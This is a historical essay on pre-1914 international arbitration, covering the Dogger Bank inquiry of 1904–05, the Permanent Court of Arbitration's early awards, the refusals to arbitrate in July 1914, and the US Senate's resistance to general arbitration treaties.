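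The conference only recommended these commissions, and only for disputes "involving neither honor nor vital interests". The original Russian draft would have required inquiry in disputes over facts, but Romania, Serbia and Greece feared that strong states would use inquiries to interfere in their internal affairs, so the delegates removed the requirement. Excluding honour and vital interests protected governments further, because even a non-binding report can damage them. For example, a government might let foreigners work out where a border post had stood but refuse to let them question its officers about a killing.

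The convention did not define honour or vital interests, so each government could decide for itself what counted as either. Two governments could still agree to investigate a matter of honour.

### The firing on the trawlers

Russia was losing its war with Japan and had sent its Baltic Fleet to the Pacific. The commander, Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky, had received warnings that Japanese torpedo boats might attack him in European waters. Lebow (1978), in *Accidentes y crisis*, traces many of these warnings to a Russian officer in Copenhagen, whose agents reported suspicious vessels to justify their cost. Rozhestvensky could not check the warnings. He authorized the officers on watch to open fire if torpedo boats were clearly about to attack.

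According to the commissioners' report, printed in the US State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States* (1905), the transport *Kamchatka* had engine trouble and fell behind. At about eight in the evening it fired on a Swedish ship and some other vessels, then radioed that it was "attacked on all sides by torpedo boats". Rozhestvensky was about 50 miles ahead and calculated that the attackers could reach him around one in the morning.

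At about that time, his four newest battleships approached some thirty steam trawlers from Hull, which were fishing near the Dogger Bank with their lights on. Another Russian division had already turned a searchlight on the nearest boats and sailed past. But the lookouts on Rozhestvensky's flagship saw a green rocket, the fishing fleet's signal to trawl on the starboard tack. Then they saw what looked like a fast vessel without lights, about two miles away, and the admiral ordered his ships to fire.

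When a searchlight showed a trawler directly ahead, Rozhestvensky signaled his ships not to fire on trawlers. By then his lookouts thought they saw a second torpedo boat on the other side, and the shooting continued. Lebow describes two fishermen holding up cod in the searchlights to show that they were fishing.

The firing lasted ten to twelve minutes. It killed two fishermen, wounded six, sank the trawler *Crane* and damaged five others. Russian shells also hit the Russian cruiser *Aurora*. The battleships then sailed on without stopping to help.

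### How close Britain came to using force

British newspapers had the story by October 24. A crowd in London jeered the Russian ambassador, Count Benckendorff, and the Liverpool Philharmonic Society dropped Tchaikovsky's Slavonic March from a concert, according to *Anglo-Russian Relations and the Dogger Bank Incident* (Smith, 1955). Britain and Russia had been rivals in Asia for decades, and that summer Russian warships had seized one British steamer and sunk another.

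Lebow points out that other accidents have killed far more people without causing a crisis. He thinks British ministers reacted so strongly to this one because they expected it to happen again. Britain depended on merchant shipping, and a fleet so quick to fire might fire on more ships on its way to the Pacific.

The tsar sent his regrets on October 25, and his government promised compensation. By October 27 Lord Lansdowne, the foreign secretary, was also demanding that Russia leave the responsible officers at the Spanish port of Vigo, accept an international inquiry, and punish anyone the inquiry found guilty. He had told Benckendorff that if the fleet sailed past Vigo, "we might find ourselves at war before the week was over".

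Count Lamsdorff, the Russian foreign minister, replied that the demand for trials and punishment was "humiliating and unacceptable to a Great Power". Then Rozhestvensky's report arrived. He said that two torpedo boats had attacked him and that the trawlers had apparently been helping them, which nobody in the British government believed.

The Admiralty told its commander at Gibraltar that he might have to stop the Russians, "by persuasion if possible, but by force if necessary". It hoped to surround them with so many ships that they could yield without disgrace. Lebow counts 28 battleships and 44 cruisers near Gibraltar, but this probably includes every ship on alert, since the orders Smith cites mention only six battleships and four armored cruisers, besides destroyers.

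Arthur Balfour, the prime minister, was due to speak at Southampton on October 28. He planned to announce either that Russia had met Britain's demands or that Britain could not let the guilty men leave for the Far East. He knew the second announcement would sound almost like a declaration of war, and Lebow reports that Balfour thought the chances of war were about even. That day Russia proposed an international commission and said it had ordered the fleet to stay at Vigo. Balfour told his audience that the two countries had agreed on an inquiry, and a newspaper reported it under the headline *The Crisis Over*.

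Sources disagree about whose idea the commission was. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case* credits France, while the historian Jan Lemnitzer, in The Conversation's *Churkin's promise*, credits Lansdowne. France and Lansdowne probably both deserve some credit. In Lebow's account, the French ambassador in London, Paul Cambon, suggested that the tsar might accept an international inquiry because he had called the Hague conference himself. Lansdowne's demands had already mentioned the Hague rules and a panel of senior naval officers. Lamsdorff then presented the plan to the tsar as his own.

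### Five admirals, and a quarrel over one word

The two governments signed the agreement in St Petersburg on November 25. The text is in the FCDO's *Declaration between the United Kingdom and Russia* (1904).

| Commissioner | Country | Who chose him |
|---|---|---|
| Sir Lewis Beaumont | Britain | British government |
| Fyodor Dubasov | Russia | Russian government |
| Ernest François Fournier | France | French government |
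| Charles Davis | United States | US government |
| Hermann von Spaun | Austria-Hungary | The other four, or the Austrian emperor if they could not agree |

The commissioners made Fournier their president. They could decide by majority, so Russia could not block a finding.

The agreement went further than the 1899 rules by requiring the commissioners to report on where responsibility lay and on "the degree of blame" of British or Russian subjects, or those of other countries. Smith describes weeks of argument over this clause. Russia first tried to remove the word "responsibility", then objected that "blame" in French implied punishment. Britain refused to give up either word. Russia accepted both after adding the reference to other countries, so that the clause no longer seemed aimed only at Russian officers. The addition also left room for Russia's story about Japanese attackers.

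Lemnitzer's article *International Commissions of Inquiry and the North Sea Incident* (2016) describes the commission as also having authority over punishment, but the agreement does not mention punishment. Russia had separately promised to try anyone the commission found guilty.

Most British newspapers liked the agreement. According to *The Russian Outrage*, a press report from London, the *Morning Post* thought it set a bad precedent because other states would have less reason to fear what Britain might do in a similar case.

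The public hearings began in Paris on January 19, 1905. Lemnitzer compares them to a criminal trial, with each side's representatives cross-examining the other's witnesses. Fishermen from Hull and four Russian officers testified. Russia maintained that Japan had attacked with torpedo boats obtained from a neutral country near the North Sea. Britain had asked governments in the region whether they knew of any Japanese activity there, and all had said no.

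### What the admirals found

The commissioners finished their report in late February.

| Question | Finding | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Were there torpedo boats among or near the trawlers? | No | Majority |
| Did the trawlers do anything hostile? | No | Unanimous |
| Was Rozhestvensky justified in opening fire? | No | Majority |
| Who was responsible for the firing? | Rozhestvensky | Majority |
| Were his standing orders excessive in wartime? | No | Majority |
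| Did the firing to starboard last too long? | Yes | Majority |
| Did he try to protect boats he recognized as trawlers? | Yes | Unanimous |
| Was there enough doubt about the danger to justify sailing on? | Yes | Unanimous |
| Should he have reported, when passing Dover, that the boats needed help? | Yes | Majority |

Dubasov, the Russian member, dissented on the torpedo boats. He remained convinced that suspicious vessels had approached with hostile intent and provoked the firing.

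Lemnitzer writes that the commission accepted Britain's explanation that the Russians had mistaken two of their own cruisers for the enemy. The commission's report is more cautious. The commissioners thought the shells that hit the *Aurora* suggested that this ship, and perhaps others, had been the first target. A lookout might have missed its lights because he saw it from behind. But the majority said they lacked the detail to determine what the battleships had fired at.

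The commissioners also never stated a degree of blame, although the agreement had asked for one. They closed by saying that their findings did not "cast any discredit upon the military qualities or the humanity" of Rozhestvensky or his squadron. This is hard to reconcile with the majority's finding that he was responsible for firing on harmless fishermen without justification. The closing statement was a diplomatic courtesy, and it left Britain with little basis for demanding a trial.

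Russia paid Britain £65,000 on March 9 to settle all the claims. It had promised to compensate the victims whatever the commission found, so the admirals did not have to rule on money.

### Why both governments accepted it

The inquiry took four months, which gave public anger time to fade. Britain feared that the culprits would disappear into the Pacific, so delay alone would not have satisfied it. Britain could let the fleet leave Vigo because Russia left a few officers behind to testify.

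It probably helped that the judges were admirals. They understood how lookouts could misread a light at night, and it was easier for Russia to have its admiral judged by fellow officers than by British officials. The judges may also have been lenient because they could imagine making the same mistake. A panel of lawyers might have written a clearer report that Russia would have found harder to accept.

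Théophile Delcassé, the French foreign minister, had good reason to end the crisis quickly, and he pressed Britain and Russia to compromise. France had been Russia's ally since the 1890s and had settled its main colonial quarrels with Britain only that April, so a war between the two could have forced it to choose a side. Germany was also trying to win Russia over. On October 27 Emperor William II wrote to the tsar proposing that Germany, Russia and France stand together against Britain and Japan.

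Arguably, the inquiry did not prevent a war, because both governments had already chosen peace. The tsar had apologized within days, and Russia was in no position to fight a second war while it was losing the first. Lansdowne had been trying for years to improve relations with Russia. Even King Edward VII, who had first called the attack a "most dastardly outrage", soon urged Lansdowne not to insist on punishing the admiral. Balfour announced a settlement almost three months before the hearings began.

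Lebow's general argument supports this view. He thinks governments often treat an incident as an accident or a provocation depending on what they want. His example is the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937. Leaders on both sides suspected that the Japanese military had attacked it deliberately, but they treated it as an accident because neither government wanted a war.

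The objection is right about what the governments wanted, but it understates how close they came to failing. Britain had told Russia that it would not let the officers go, Russia had called Britain's terms humiliating, and two fleets were close together off Spain. The promise of an inquiry gave the British government something to tell voters, and the tsar could present the inquiry as his own proposal under his own convention. The promise mattered more than the findings, since Russia's commissioner never accepted the main one. British warships also mattered, and Russia might have offered less without them.

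### The 1907 rules and the Bryan treaties

At the second Hague conference, in 1907, Russia tried to remove the rule that limited commissions to finding facts. Lemnitzer reports that other delegates rejected this because they feared it could lead to an international criminal court. The conference expanded the rules from six articles to 28, adding detailed provisions on witnesses, documents and visits to the scene. It also moved away from the trial-like hearings in Paris by requiring lawyers for the two sides to question witnesses through the president. The rules still excluded disputes involving honour, though the Dogger Bank commission had just dealt with one that clearly did.

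William Jennings Bryan, who became US secretary of state in 1913, took the opposite approach. The treaties he negotiated with about thirty governments covered every kind of dispute, including those over honour and vital interests. If diplomacy failed, the two countries would send the dispute to a five-member commission, which normally had a year to report. Each country named one of its own citizens and one foreigner, and the two governments agreed on the fifth member. Both countries promised not to go to war before the commission reported, but they were free to act as they chose afterwards.

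Bryan could leave out the vital-interests exception because he asked governments only to wait for an inquiry's findings, not to obey them. Even waiting was a serious commitment for a country whose military plans depended on speed. Germany, whose chief delegate had warned in 1899 that arbitration would give its rivals time to mobilize, never signed one of these treaties. Britain and France signed in September 1914, when they were already at war with Germany.

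The Bryan commissions were almost never used. In the best-known case, in 1992, a commission under the 1914 treaty with Chile set the compensation for the murders in Washington of Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean minister, and his colleague Ronni Moffitt.

Inquiries on the Hague model were also rare. WorldCourts' *International Commissions of Inquiry* lists only three after the Dogger Bank report:

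- the German sinking of the steamer *Tiger* (1918);
- the loss of the Dutch steamer *Tubantia* (1922);
- a clash between a Danish warship and the British trawler *Red Crusader* (1962).

The list leaves out at least one inquiry, which France and Italy held in 1912 into the capture of a mail steamer off Tunisia. All these cases involved ships and a limited set of events, which suited a small panel of experts.

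Inquiries by international organizations have been more common, as *Commissions of Inquiry and the Jus ad Bellum* shows, but they do not always have the consent of both sides. In 1932 a League of Nations commission under Lord Lytton rejected Japan's claim that it had acted in self-defense in Manchuria. Japan left the League the following year and kept the territory.

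## Which disputes reached the Permanent Court of Arbitration before 1914?

Tribunals of the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) decided 14 disputes between October 1902 and June 1914. Great powers faced each other in half of them, and no government rejected an award. But most of the cases were about money, ships or fishing, and only one, over six deserters in Morocco, had brought two great powers close to war. Governments settled the larger crises of these years by bargaining and threats. In July 1914 Serbia and the tsar each suggested sending the Austro-Serbian dispute to The Hague, but neither suggestion was adopted.

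### The fourteen awards

The register in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Cases* lists 16 arbitrations from 1902 to 1914. Tribunals did not decide two of them, over church property in Portugal and French claims against Peru, until after the First World War. The other 14 follow.

| Award | Parties | Subject | Result | Obeyed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1902 | United States, Mexico | Interest on the Pious Fund, a Catholic fund | Mexico to pay arrears and a yearly sum | Yes, until the Mexican Revolution; balance settled in 1967 |
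| 1904 | Germany, Britain and Italy, Venezuela | Order of payment to creditors | Blockading powers first | Yes |
| 1905 | Germany, France and Britain, Japan | Tax on houses in former foreign settlements | Japan could not levy it | Yes, though its scope stayed in dispute |
| 1905 | France, Britain | French flags on dhows from Muscat | Old flags stayed; very few new ones | Yes |
| 1909 | France, Germany | Deserters at Casablanca | Blame divided | Yes |
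| 1909 | Norway, Sweden | Sea boundary near the Grisbådarna fishing banks | Sweden got the main banks | Yes |
| 1910 | Britain, United States | North Atlantic fisheries | Divided | Yes, with changes agreed in 1912 |
| 1910 | United States, Venezuela | Orinoco Steamship Company | Earlier award partly void | Yes |
| 1911 | France, Britain | Savarkar, an Indian prisoner who escaped at Marseille | Britain could keep him | Nothing to carry out |
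| 1912 | Italy, Peru | Debt to the Canevaro brothers | Peru to pay part | Yes |
| 1912 | Russia, Turkey | Interest on late war indemnities | Turkey owed none | Nothing to pay |
| 1913 | France, Italy | Seizure of the steamer *Carthage* | Italy to pay 160,000 francs | Yes |
| 1913 | France, Italy | Seizure of the steamer *Manouba* | Italy to pay 4,000 francs | Yes |
| 1914 | Netherlands, Portugal | Border on Timor | Dutch line | Yes |

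Sorted by what was at stake and by who was involved, the cases look like this:

| Stakes | Great powers on both sides | Great power and smaller state | Two smaller states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some danger of war | Casablanca | None | None |
| Territory, fishing or jurisdiction | Muscat, fisheries, Savarkar, *Carthage*, *Manouba* | None | Grisbådarna, Timor |
| Money | Japanese house tax | Pious Fund, Venezuelan debts, Orinoco, Canevaro, Russian indemnities | None |

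Great powers therefore faced each other in seven cases, or eight counting the Venezuelan case, in which the United States and France opposed the blockading powers. Austria-Hungary was never a party, although Heinrich Lammasch, a law professor from Vienna, sat on four of the tribunals.

Some of the smaller cases did involve honour. In January 1912, during Italy's war with Turkey, an Italian warship stopped the *Manouba*, a French steamer carrying 29 Turkish passengers. They belonged to a Red Crescent mission, but Italy suspected them of being soldiers. As the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *French Postal Vessel "Manouba"* explains, the arbitrators ruled that Italy should have asked for the passengers before seizing the ship. France also wanted damages for the insult to its flag. The arbitrators refused because they considered a public finding against Italy a serious enough penalty.

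### Venezuela's creditors

To end the blockade by Germany, Britain and Italy in 1902–1903, Venezuela set aside 30 percent of the customs receipts at the ports of La Guaira and Puerto Cabello for its foreign creditors. The three blockading countries wanted to be paid first, while the other creditors wanted equal treatment. They all asked the tsar to choose three arbitrators from countries with no claims, and he named Lammasch and two Russians, Martens and the justice minister, Nikolai Muravyov.

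In February 1904 the three arbitrators ruled unanimously for the blockading powers. They based their decision mainly on the negotiations that ended the blockade (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Preferential Treatment of Claims of Blockading Powers Against Venezuela*, 1904). Venezuela had accepted the justice of the three blockading countries' claims in principle and had offered special guarantees to them alone. The other creditors had not protested at the time. The arbitrators declined to judge the blockade itself but noted that Venezuela had refused to arbitrate with Germany and Britain since 1901.

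The Spectator (1904) described the decision as fair because the powers that had borne the cost and risk of the blockade had made Venezuela yield. It also called the sum "ridiculously small". According to a minister's answer in Hansard (1904), the preferred German claims came to about £83,000 and the British claims admitted by then to about £363,000.

The ruling was a defensible reading of the documents, but Venezuela had negotiated them under blockade. The ruling gave creditors a reason to send warships, since doing so could get them paid sooner. The 1907 convention on contract debts reduced that incentive, but it would not have protected a debtor that refused arbitration, as Venezuela had.

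### The deserters of Casablanca

The French troops occupying Casablanca in 1908 included the Foreign Legion, which had many German soldiers. On September 25, six deserters from the Legion tried to board a German steamer with the German consulate's help. Three were German, one was Swiss, one Austrian and one Polish, according to the Dominion's *Casablanca Incident* (1908). French soldiers arrested all six at the port, threatened the consulate's staff with a revolver and beat its Moroccan guard.

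Both governments were ready to arbitrate, but Bülow, now the German chancellor, wanted France to apologize first. According to The Spectator (1909), this demand very nearly caused a European war, and Bülow dropped it partly because of a French report on the incident. On November 10 the two governments agreed that arbitrators would first decide who was at fault, and that each government would then express regret for its own agents' conduct. This meant that neither had to apologize for something it denied.

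Both countries had a legal claim to the three German deserters, because the German consul had jurisdiction over Germans in Morocco and the occupying French army had jurisdiction over its own soldiers. Each government named two arbitrators, one of its own citizens and one foreigner. France chose Sir Edward Fry as its foreign arbitrator, and Germany chose Johannes Kriege from among its own citizens. Fry and Kriege had been on opposite sides of the debate over compulsory arbitration in 1907. The four arbitrators chose a Swede, Hjalmar Hammarskjöld, as umpire.

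The award, in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Deserters of Casablanca* (1909), gave each government something:

- the army's jurisdiction came first, because the men were still in a town under French military control;
- the consulate had no right to protect even the German deserters, but its mistake was excusable because the law was unclear;
- the consulate's secretary had knowingly tried to smuggle out the three men who were not German, and the consul had signed their safe-conduct without reading it;
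- the French should have offered to leave the German deserters at the consulate until the two sides had settled who had jurisdiction, and had used unnecessary force.

France won on the main point and kept the six deserters. Papers Past's *French Foreign Legion, Deserters Sentenced* reports that a French military court sentenced them to between five and ten years in prison. But the German government could point to the criticism of the French soldiers, and a semi-official German newspaper, quoted in the Auckland Star's *Casablanca Incident* (1909), called the outcome dignified and entirely satisfactory.

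The judges may have been so even-handed because they wanted both governments to accept the result. Their job was also easier than the danger of November 1908 suggests, because France and Germany had signed an agreement on Morocco in February 1909, three months before the tribunal first met. As in the Dogger Bank crisis, agreeing to seek a judgment probably did more to keep the peace than the judgment itself.

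### The North Atlantic fisheries

An 1818 treaty between Britain and the United States let Americans fish "forever" alongside British subjects off parts of Newfoundland, Labrador and the Magdalen Islands. Elsewhere, the United States gave up fishing within three miles of British North American coasts and bays. The two countries had argued over the treaty since Britain seized American boats in 1821–1822, and the dispute became serious again in 1905, when Newfoundland severely restricted American fishing. They kept the peace with temporary agreements from 1906, and in January 1909 they sent seven questions to The Hague under a general arbitration treaty signed the year before.

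The main question was whether Britain could regulate American fishermen without American consent. The United Nations' *The North Atlantic Coast Fisheries Case* (1910) records that the tribunal held it could, because a treaty right to fish did not give the United States a share in governing British waters. But the rules had to be reasonable, made in good faith and fair to both countries' fishermen. If the United States objected to a rule, Britain could not be the one to decide whether it was reasonable.

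Britain also won on bays. The Americans wanted most large bays treated as open sea beyond three miles from the shore. The majority measured the three miles from a line across the bay. Luis Drago, the Argentine member, dissented because he thought the majority had given no clear way to draw that line. The United States won most of the other points. Its captains could hire foreign crews and did not have to pay harbor dues from which Newfoundlanders were exempt.

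The tribunal's best idea was its plan for future disputes. Under it, Britain and its colonies would publish new fishing rules two months before they took effect. If the United States objected to a rule, it would not apply to Americans until a three-member commission, including a neutral umpire, had found it reasonable. Unlike the fur-seal arbitrators of 1893, the tribunal left rule-making to Britain and its colonies and gave the United States a way to challenge the rules. The two countries adopted the plan with some changes in July 1912.

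This case was easier in one way, because both governments with rights under the treaty were before the tribunal. Even so, it took 92 years to settle what one article meant.

### The Orinoco Steamship Company

The Orinoco case came from a claims commission set up after the Venezuelan blockade. The United States claimed about $1.4 million for a shipping company that had lost its monopoly on the Orinoco. In 1904 the commission's Dutch umpire, Charles Barge, awarded about $28,000. The United States protested that his award was void, although the agreement had made it final. The United Nations' *The Orinoco Steamship Company Case* (1910) describes years of negotiation over this and other claims, during which the two countries broke off relations. In 1909 a new Venezuelan government agreed that three arbitrators would decide whether Barge's award was void and, if it was, would decide the claim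 again.

The arbitrators refused to reopen the largest part, worth about $1.2 million. They held that it had been Barge's job to interpret the company's contracts, and that if a mistake in doing so made an award void, every loser could appeal. But they annulled his decision on four smaller items. The 1903 agreement had told him to decide by "absolute equity" and to ignore technical objections and local law. He had rejected these items partly because the company had not formally notified Venezuela when it took over the debts, an objection he had been told to ignore. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Orinoco Steamship Company Case* (1910), the arbitrators explain that an umpire exceeds his powers if he decides a question that was not submitted to him or disregards the rules he was told to apply.

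After six years of dispute, the United States gained only $46,867, with 3 percent interest, plus $7,000 in costs. The tribunal carefully distinguished excess of power from ordinary error and left the rest of the award in place.

The case also showed that a losing state could take its complaint about an award to a new tribunal instead of judging the complaint itself, as the United States had done over Maine in 1832. But the other side had to agree. A strong state could press Venezuela to reopen a final award, and it is hard to imagine Venezuela getting the United States to do the same.

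### Morocco and Bosnia

France and Germany quarreled twice over control of Morocco and did not take either dispute to arbitration. In 1905 Germany challenged French attempts to control the country and demanded an international conference. Bülow hoped to weaken France's new understanding with Britain, which arbitration could not have done. The conference, held at Algeciras in 1906, mostly supported France. In 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to Agadir, and that November it accepted a French protectorate in return for part of the French Congo. The two governments negotiated these terms themselves but agreed to arbitrate disputes over what the new treaty meant.

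The Bosnian crisis is harder to explain this way. Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina on October 6, 1908, eleven days after the arrests at Casablanca. The 1878 Treaty of Berlin had allowed it to occupy and administer the provinces, so whether it could annex them was a legal question, and Austria-Hungary would probably have lost in arbitration.

Austria-Hungary had no reason to risk arbitration over Bosnia and Herzegovina, which its army already held. It refused to attend a conference unless the other powers first agreed to accept the annexation. Russia, the main objector, was in a poor position to ask for arbitration because its foreign minister had privately discussed accepting the annexation in exchange for Austrian help over the Turkish Straits. Turkey accepted payment for the provinces. In March 1909 Germany demanded that Russia accept the annexation, and Russia, still weak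 from its defeat by Japan, gave way. Serbia then had to promise to be a good neighbour to Austria-Hungary.

### July 1914

On July 23, 1914, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept a list of demands over the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Serbia accepted most of them but refused to let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in a criminal investigation on its soil. At the end of its reply, Serbia offered to submit the question to the tribunal at The Hague or to the great powers if Austria-Hungary was not satisfied.

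The Austro-Hungarian minister in Belgrade broke off relations and left within the hour. Most of his government's leaders had agreed on July 7 to make demands that Serbia would have to reject, because they wanted a war that would end Serbia as a threat. A tribunal could have decided whether the demand for foreign investigators violated Serbian independence, and a commission of inquiry could have examined whether Serbian officials had helped the assassins. Neither proceeding could have ended Serbia as a threat, and the delay would have given Russia time to prepare.

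Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, proposed a conference of four powers instead. The German foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, refused on July 27, objecting that it would practically amount to a court of arbitration.

Tsar Nicholas raised The Hague again on July 29, the day after Austria-Hungary declared war, telegraphing Emperor William that it would be right to give the Austro-Serbian problem to "the Hague conference". His wording was vague, since no conference was sitting, and Russian diplomats do not seem to have turned the suggestion into a formal proposal. William ignored it in his reply. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told his ambassador in St Petersburg that the idea was out of the question. Germany was supporting its ally's war and did not want to lose its lead in mobilizing. Russia began mobilizing against Austria-Hungary the same day, which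 made the tsar's idea easier to dismiss. Germany left his telegram out of the documents it published in August, and Russia published it the next year.

Realist critics later cited the outbreak of war in 1914 as evidence against the whole arbitration movement. The war is weaker evidence about the PCA, because Austria-Hungary had never promised to take its disputes with Serbia to the court.

### What the court added

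Governments could arbitrate without the PCA, and usually did. Its tribunals issued just over one award a year, about a quarter of the rate the *Britannica* reports for all arbitrations in 1880–1900. Mexico and the United States could have set up another commission for the Pious Fund dispute, and Chile and Argentina took their border dispute to London for arbitration.

The PCA made arbitration quicker to arrange. In the Casablanca compromis (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 1908), France and Germany adopted the 1907 Hague rules, which neither had yet ratified, for anything their agreement did not cover. The award came eight months after the incident. The Venezuelan case also brought eleven governments, most of them creditors with competing claims, before one tribunal, which would have been difficult to arrange from scratch.

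The court also began to acquire regular judges. Four of the five Casablanca arbitrators, for example, decided the *Manouba* case. Lawyers who wanted a consistent body of law were still dissatisfied. Lima, in *The Creation of the Permanent Court of Arbitration*, describes fierce criticism of the court's structure and of how little its awards developed international law. The Casablanca award supports the critics, because the judges refused to lay down a general rule on which jurisdiction came first. But the Orinoco award gave later tribunals a usable test for excess of power.

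No case shows the court persuading an unwilling great power to arbitrate. Its most important effect on governments' willingness to arbitrate was probably indirect, because a general arbitration treaty could now name a forum and a procedure in a single sentence. Britain and the United States relied on such a treaty, signed in 1908, to bring the fisheries case to The Hague.

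## Which disputes did governments refuse to arbitrate, and why did the US Senate block general treaties?

Most governments would not promise to arbitrate disputes that touched their vital interests, independence or honour, and they kept the right to decide which disputes those were. Between 1897 and 1912 American presidents sent the Senate four rounds of general arbitration treaties. Only the Root treaties of 1908–1909 came into force, and they let the Senate refuse any particular case. The Senate resisted general treaties in large part because it wanted to keep that power. Many senators also wanted to keep certain subjects, such as the Monroe Doctrine and immigration, away from foreign judges altogether.

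### The exception of 1903

Britain and France signed a three-article treaty in London on October 14, 1903 (*Agreement between the United Kingdom and France*, UK Treaty Series, 1903). They promised to send the Permanent Court of Arbitration any dispute "of a legal nature", or about the meaning of a treaty between them, that their diplomats could not settle. They excluded disputes that affected "the vital interests, the independence, or the honour of the two Contracting States", or that concerned "the interests of third Parties". The treaty ran for five years, and the two governments renewed it in 1908 and 1913.

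The treaty named nobody to decide whether the exception applied, so each government judged for itself. It also required a separate compromis for every case, so a government could avoid arbitration by declining to sign one, without having to claim that its honour was at stake.

The International Law Association had already closed this gap in the model rules it adopted at Brussels in 1895, which are reprinted in *International Arbitration. International Tribunals* (Darby, 1904). Under these rules, if two states disagreed about whether their treaty covered a dispute, either could insist on arbitrating that question first. Britain and France did not adopt such a rule.

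Other governments soon copied the formula. Britain used it in 1904 in treaties with Italy, Spain and Germany, among others, and the United States modeled its own treaties on it that year. Governments concluded more than 120 two-country arbitration treaties between 1900 and 1914, according to *William Howard Taft and the Taft Arbitration Treaties* (Noyes, 2011), although not all of them contained the exception.

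A few governments agreed to arbitrate without this restriction, including Chile and Argentina in 1902 and the five members of the Central American court in 1907. Denmark signed unrestricted treaties with the Netherlands in 1904, Italy in 1905 and Portugal in 1907. It had little to fear from these countries, so it gave up little by signing. Chile and Argentina took a larger risk, although their most dangerous dispute was already before the arbitrator.

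### Was a treaty with the exception worth signing?

The main argument for the exception was that without it, governments would refuse to sign, or would sign and then break their word. In 1896 The Spectator argued that each nation had to be free, in an extreme case, to refuse to submit a matter "to any tribunal under the sun". It called a treaty without that freedom "intolerable".

William Howard Taft, the US president from 1909 to 1913, made the best argument against excluding questions of honour and vital interest from arbitration treaties. He pointed out that these were the questions likely to cause wars, and said that treaties that left them out settled only questions that "never would involve war in their settlement anyhow". He also thought a government could call almost anything a vital interest and so escape arbitration whenever it liked.

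Taft was right that the exception left little obligation, but the treaties still had some use between governments that wanted to settle. In 1903 The Spectator's *Lord Lansdowne has signed an agreement with the French Government* predicted that most existing Anglo-French disputes could go to The Hague under the new treaty. France and Britain took two cases there in the next eight years, over the Muscat dhows and the prisoner Savarkar. But they settled their larger colonial quarrels, including those over Egypt and Morocco, by bargaining in April 1904.

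### The treaty of 1897

The first of the American treaties, in some ways the boldest, came out of the talks that followed the Venezuelan crisis of 1895. According to the encyclopedia article *Olney-Pauncefote Treaty*, Lord Salisbury proposed a treaty with limited terms, while Richard Olney wanted arbitration to cover as much as possible and the awards to be securely binding.

Territory was the hardest subject. In July 1896 the British government told the House of Lords, as Hansard records, that arbitrations could take years, during which nobody would have a secure title to the disputed land or a clear duty to protect it. It cited an African case that had already lasted seven or eight years. Olney answered that Britain and the United States were unlikely to have such disputes.

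Olney and the British ambassador, Sir Julian Pauncefote, signed a compromise on January 11, 1897. It had different tribunals for different kinds of dispute.

| Dispute | Tribunal | When the award became final |
|---|---|---|
| Money claims up to £100,000 | One arbitrator from each side and an umpire | By majority |
| Larger money claims and other claims of right, except over territory | The same, with a possible review by five members | If unanimous; otherwise by majority after any review |
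| Territory, and principles of grave importance to national rights | Three judges from each side, with no umpire | By five votes to one; a smaller majority counted only if neither government protested within three months |

Under the rule for territory, a country that protested a decision could lose land only if two of its own three judges had voted against it. If the judges split more evenly and one side rejected the result, both governments promised not to use force until one of them had invited a friendly power to mediate.

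The treaty had no vital-interests exception. If a government thought a money claim raised a grave question of principle, it had to ask the tribunal to send the case to the panel of six, and the tribunal decided whether to do so. In his *Special Message* to the Senate, Cleveland admitted that the treaty might disappoint people who wanted "immediate, unlimited, and irrevocable arbitration", but he considered it a long step in the right direction.

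Britain and the United States used a similar panel in 1903 for the boundary of southern Alaska, although that treaty required only a simple majority. The American government thought Britain's claim almost frivolous and would not risk letting an umpire decide it. The members were three Americans, two Canadians and the lord chief justice of England, Lord Alverstone, who voted with the Americans on the main questions. Canadians were furious, but the boundary stayed where the panel had put it. One of the American members was Senator Henry Cabot Lodge of Massachusetts, who later led the opposition to Taft's treaties.

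### Three votes short

The Senate's foreign relations committee supported the treaty of 1897 but made large changes to it. The Ann Arbor Democrat's *Arbitration Treaty*, a news report from February 1897, describes two of them. The committee agreed unanimously that no question affecting either country's "foreign or domestic policy" could go to arbitration without a special agreement. It also voted nine to one to remove King Oscar II of Sweden and Norway, who was to provide an umpire under the treaty if the two sides could not agree on one.

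According to the Thames Star's *The Arbitration Treaty*, in March the committee also dropped the requirement that the arbitrators be judges and instead let the president nominate them, subject to the Senate's approval.

Under the US Constitution, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty. On May 5, 1897, the Senate voted 43 to 26 in favour of the treaty, three votes short of the 46 it needed (Voteview, *55th Congress > Senate > Vote 34*).

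The committee's amendments show that senators wanted to protect American policy and their own powers. But these concerns do not easily explain the final vote, because the amendments had already addressed most of them. Other grievances probably decided it. Senators from silver-mining states resented Britain as the leading defender of the gold standard, and many Irish-Americans opposed any agreement with it. The Oamaru Mail's *The Arbitration Treaty* reported in January that some aggressive nationalists in the Senate hoped to punish Olney for his Cuba policy, because they wanted the United States to support a rebellion there against Spain. This was a correspondent's prediction months before the vote, and Olney had left office by May. Still, the treaty would have passed if three opponents had changed sides.

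### One word in the Hay treaties

In 1904 and 1905 Secretary of State John Hay negotiated treaties that copied the Anglo-French formula, including its exception. They required a "special agreement" before each arbitration. President Theodore Roosevelt believed he could make these agreements himself, because the Senate would already have approved the general treaty. The Senate insisted on approving each agreement, and in February 1905 it replaced "agreement" with "treaty".

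Roosevelt refused to ratify the amended treaties. According to Noyes, Roosevelt thought the change had reduced the duty to arbitrate to an empty "agreement to agree". He had a point, because the president could already refuse a case by invoking vital interests, and now one more than a third of the senators could block a case for any reason.

The Senate also had a serious argument: the terms of a compromis could affect who won, as with the fifty-year rule in the Venezuelan case. If the Senate had approved general treaties without keeping a say in those terms, it would have given up much of its influence over the result.

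Roosevelt and most senators were Republicans, so party rivalry cannot explain this dispute. Hostility to Britain cannot explain it either, because the Senate made the same demand about treaties with other countries.

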